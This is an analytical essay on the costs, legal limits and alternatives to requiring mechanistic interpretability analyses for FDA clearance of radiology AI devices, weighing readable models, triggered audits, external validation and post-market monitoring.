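Requiring a mechanistic explanation for every product would take up scarce experts' time and delay some useful software. If the analysis were unreliable, it would also raise many false alarms. Asking for the analysis only when tests leave a specific doubt would reduce most of these problems. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these burdens for a commercial imaging product, so their size is largely guesswork.

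### Expert time and delay

Computing would probably be a small part of the cost. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) explains models that read microscope slides of tissue. The method splits the models' internal activity into named concepts, such as types of cell. One version took about 66.5 seconds per slide for this step, and a faster one took 5.5 milliseconds.

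Reviewing the features by hand would be slower. Glyph, a project that extracted features from hospital data, produced 4,285 features, 343 of them from images. If an expert needed ten minutes to label and check each one, the image features would take about 57 hours and the full set about 18 working weeks. Engineers would then have to remove features and measure the effect.

The regulator would need experts too. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If each file took a specialist one week, the agency would need five or six full-time specialists who understood both radiology and how neural networks work internally. A narrower question would reduce the work for both the agency and the manufacturer. Checking whether a collapsed-lung detector relies on chest drains requires examining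 a few of the network's features on a suitable set of X-rays, not cataloguing everything it has learned.

Companies already complain about delay. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, whose subsidiary makes the Annalise software, petitioned the FDA to let experienced makers skip 510(k) review for some new products and monitor them after sale instead. Its main argument, as Carey describes it in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, is that an "innovation gap" leaves American hospitals with fewer AI tools than European ones. The FDA received one application for Annalise Enterprise on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on 3 March 2026, so an extra month would have lengthened that review by about a third.

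A maker could avoid much of this delay by doing the analysis during development. Poor testing also causes delays. When the FDA refused the petition in April 2026, it said that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the makers had won clearance before. Delay harms patients only if the product would have helped them, which few makers have shown in trials.

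### Trade secrets, updates and small firms

Makers may fear that an account of a network's features would help competitors copy it. This justifies keeping the details out of public summaries, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that already holds confidential files. The American College of Radiology (2026) suggested a similar arrangement if the FDA granted Harrison.ai's petition. Makers would put their test methods and other technical material in a confidential master file, which the agency could read without starting an inspection. An independent laboratory running its own experiments would also need the trained network, which the maker would reasonably want a contract to protect.

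Updates are a harder problem, because a retrained network may use different features. When it refused the petition, the FDA encouraged makers to use predetermined change control plans. The radiologists' society RSNA (2026) wants these plans to be mandatory, with a detailed history of every version. A plan could also list the internal experiments to repeat after each update. The maker of a skin classifier, for example, might check that removing the ink feature still prevents false alarms on the same photographs, and redo the full analysis only if the result changed. Updates are a worse problem for clinical trials, because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, a product may be obsolete by the time its trial ends.

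A fixed cost also favours large firms. For example, if an analysis cost $300,000, a company with 600 hospital customers would pay $500 per hospital, while a start-up with 15 would pay $20,000. Shared software, a public laboratory or a single analysis of a widely used foundation model would narrow the difference.

However, the American College of Radiology warned that if the FDA did less review before sale, hospitals would have to check products themselves. Hospitals receive no dedicated payment for this, and small practices may lack the staff.

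### Would makers have to use less accurate models?

A company that couldn't explain its deep network might replace it with a simpler model that missed more disease. Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her theoretical argument has three steps:

- A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well. She calls this collection the Rashomon set.
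- If the collection is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.
- Accurate, readable models therefore often exist, even if they are hard to find.

This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't show that one exists for a particular task. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common. Her best evidence comes from tables in which every column already means something. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences are about as accurate. A single pixel of an X-ray has no such meaning, so a model that reads X-rays must first build its own features.

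For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks. During training, such a network picks out parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a sparrow. It then scores a new picture by its resemblance to them:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the similarity between part of the new picture and one prototype, and each w is the weight the network gives that prototype. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as prototypes, so that a doctor can look up those patients' records.

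Results in medicine are less consistent. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues trained two prototype networks to predict 14 labels from chest X-rays. One did little better than guessing, and the other made useful predictions for only a few labels. The researchers used the published code with its default settings, so careful tuning might have helped. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes matching the accuracy of opaque models as an unresolved challenge. Another readable design, the concept bottleneck model, first scores named signs, such as fluid around the lung, then bases its diagnosis on those scores. According to *NEURO-GUARD* (2025), these models need expensive labels and often lose accuracy.

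Wienholt and colleagues had more success with a simpler design of their own. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately and averages the results:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) ÷ 64

No square can affect another's score, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. On ten findings, the model's AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. On all 14 labels, its AUC was 0.902 compared with 0.911, and its sensitivity was 76.3% compared with 79.8%. The clearest loss was for pneumonia. The design also can't combine information from distant parts of an image, which a doctor does when linking an enlarged heart to cloudiness in both lungs.

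On one X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly flagged for a collapsed lung, the map followed the path of a chest tube. The readable model had therefore learned the familiar shortcut of using the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung, though its map made this easy to see. Heatmaps of the ordinary network also highlighted the tube. MedicalPatchNet can't isolate a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner texture, and the network that scores each square is still opaque. A regulator that accepted such a model in place of a mechanistic explanation would know where in the image the evidence was, but not what the network had detected there.

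Lazard and colleagues found a larger difference on tissue slides. The model they built to be readable had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the best opaque model. They consider this loss small, but the readable model ranks about 10 in 100 pairs of slides wrongly, compared with 4 for the opaque one. An ordinary classifier, explained after training, was almost as accurate as the best model. Its explanations scored only 0.50 out of 1 for agreement with known signs of each disease, though random explanations scored 0.09.

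Readable models can also be useful without matching the best opaque model. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports benefits from a readable model in screening for early diabetic retinopathy. Overall, readable models seem to lose little accuracy when the signs of disease are local, and more when the model must combine information from across the image. A rule that required an explanation but allowed any model would be less likely to reduce accuracy than a rule that required a readable one.

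### Could the FDA legally ask for one?

Since 1997, US law has required the FDA to take a "least burdensome" approach to device review, without changing the standard for clearance. When a maker seeks 510(k) clearance for a product whose technology differs from its predicate's, the FDA may request only information that is necessary to decide whether the two are substantially equivalent. The law defines "necessary" as the "minimum required information", and the agency must consider the least burdensome way for the maker to provide it. FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019) summarises the principle as "need to know versus nice to know".

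Under this rule, the FDA would find it hard to justify demanding a mechanistic explanation in every application. It has authorised more than a thousand AI devices without one, so it would struggle to argue that it needs one to reach a decision.

The FDA could more easily justify a request based on a specific doubt. If a maker's test set contained only 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, the agency could reasonably ask for more evidence. The maker might offer another 200 such X-rays instead of an analysis of the model's internals, and the FDA would have to consider that alternative if it was less burdensome. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates “Least Burdensome” Guidance After 17 Years* notes that makers can cite these principles when they contest a request for more information.

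Writing the requirement into the special controls for a new type of device would not entirely avoid the problem, because the FDA's policy is to apply the same principles when it writes regulations. The agency would still need a good reason for the requirement.

The rule may even discourage voluntary disclosure. Under the 2019 guidance, makers should not submit information unrelated to the decision, so a company with inconclusive results from an internal analysis has a defensible reason to leave them out.

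### What an imperfect audit would do

The following numbers are invented. Regulators audit 1,000 products, 100 of which hide a serious shortcut. The audit finds half of the faulty products and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900:

flagged = (50% × 100) + (20% × 900) = 50 + 180 = 230

Only 50 of the 230 flags, or 22%, are correct, and 50 of the 770 products that pass are faulty. Passing the audit lowers a product's chance of hiding a serious shortcut only from 10% to 6.5%, which is little reassurance for what the audit costs.

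A better audit might find 80% of the faulty products and wrongly flag only 5% of the sound ones. Regulators could also audit only the 200 products they judge riskiest. Suppose these include 60 of the 100 faulty ones.

| Invented case | Products audited | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Faulty products missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit, all products | 1,000 | 50 | 180 | 50 |
| Better audit, all products | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 20 |
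| Original audit, riskier products | 200 | 30 | 28 | 70 |
| Better audit, riskier products | 200 | 48 | 7 | 52 |

The better audit of 200 products finds almost as many faults as the original audit of all 1,000, with 7 false alarms instead of 180. But this depends on regulators choosing the 200 well. If they picked at random, they would expect to include only 20 faulty products, and the original audit would find ten of those.

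The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. If the regulator refuses every product the original audit flags, it keeps 50 faulty products from patients, but also 180 sound ones. If a flag leads to a further test, such as editing the suspected cue out of the images, most false alarms add only the cost of that test.

Nobody knows the real error rates of audits on commercial imaging products. Regulators could estimate them by planting shortcuts in test networks and counting how many the auditors find. Lan and colleagues argue that a system for auditing mechanistic findings should be tested and refined in practice before anyone adopts or trusts it. They also warn that exhaustive checks of the largest models could require too much computing.

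### The options compared

The first four options in the table differ in how much interpretability evidence they require. The other three are tests or checks that a regulator could use instead or as well.

| Option | What it can catch | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Faults that the usual performance tests cover | Shortcuts that also work in the test images | The regulator, from the maker's file |
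| Statement of what is known about how the model works | Missing evidence and exaggerated claims | Any shortcut the maker hasn't looked for | Anyone can read it, but only someone with the file can verify it |
| Analysis on a trigger | The cause of a known problem, and perhaps other cues | Shortcuts in products that set off no trigger | The regulator or a laboratory with access to the network |
| Analysis for every clearance | Perhaps some cues that nobody suspected | Features the analysis fails to find, and faults outside the network | The same people, for every product |
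| External validation at unseen sites | Cues that work only at the training hospitals | Cues found everywhere, such as chest drains | A laboratory with images the maker hasn't used |
| Adding or removing a suspected cue | Whether that cue changes the output | Cues that nobody names | Anyone who can run the product on edited or paired images |
| Monitoring after sale | Falling accuracy and failures at particular hospitals | Errors that nobody confirms, and cues that nobody records | Hospitals, the regulator or an independent registry |

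The least burdensome new requirement would be a statement of whether the system's mechanism is known, for which drug labels already provide a model. Rudin has also proposed a milder alternative to her ban on opaque models. Companies that sold an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task, so buyers could judge whether the opacity was worthwhile.

The radiology societies want more transparency, but neither asks for a mechanistic explanation. The American College of Radiology would have wanted a public "model card" for each exempted product if the FDA had granted the exemption. RSNA opposed the exemption and wants doctors and regulators to have "appropriate visibility" into the assumptions and trade-offs that influence an output. That visibility could include internal features, but RSNA's detailed recommendations concern data sources, subgroup results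 and changes between versions.

For a triggered analysis, the regulator would have to publish the triggers in advance. Autonomous use is an obvious one, since no radiologist would be there to catch an error. Another is a difference between subgroups that the maker can't explain, such as a detector that does worse on women for no known reason. Unlike the autonomous-use trigger, this one works only if testing reveals the difference, so it would miss a shortcut that affects an unrecorded group. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee came closest to proposing a condition for every clearance. They wanted explainable AI to be a prerequisite for clinical use, but didn't specify mechanistic explanations.

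External validation can change which model a maker should sell. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the model with the best validation results was right on only 77.6% of scans from an outside collection, a fall of 17.8 percentage points. Another model fell 0.3 points, to 95.0%. The outside images must be new to the model, however. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models for tuberculosis, reports that one foundation model's developers had already used a public collection that could otherwise have served as an external test. For several other models, nobody could tell whether the developers had used it. A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping a private set of images.

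Abulibdeh and colleagues want much more testing on patients. Before clearance, makers would test on varied stored data and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients in routine care, and afterward they would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients measuring outcomes such as death and serious illness. These trials could show whether a product helps, which no internal analysis can do, but they could easily miss a shortcut such as relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. If 2% of patients had a collapsed lung and a fifth of those had no drain, a study of 500 would include about two patients with an undrained collapsed lung, and a trial of 2,000 about eight.

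Testing a system by adding or removing a cue requires far fewer patients. A regulator could keep a list of known cues for each type of product, such as drains, ink, rulers and text, and require makers to test for all of them. It could add new cues as audits or incidents revealed them. Other makers could then test for those cues cheaply, without repeating the expensive analysis one company had already done.

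Monitoring after sale has the most support from the radiology societies. The American College of Radiology wanted makers of exempted products to join an independent national registry that compared results across hospitals and patient groups. RSNA wants companies and hospitals to report problems directly to the FDA. The agency doubts that monitoring can replace review, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring among the agency's reasons for refusing the exemption petition. One limit is that doctors often don't learn the true diagnosis in time. After a screening mammogram, for example, they may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's alert was right.
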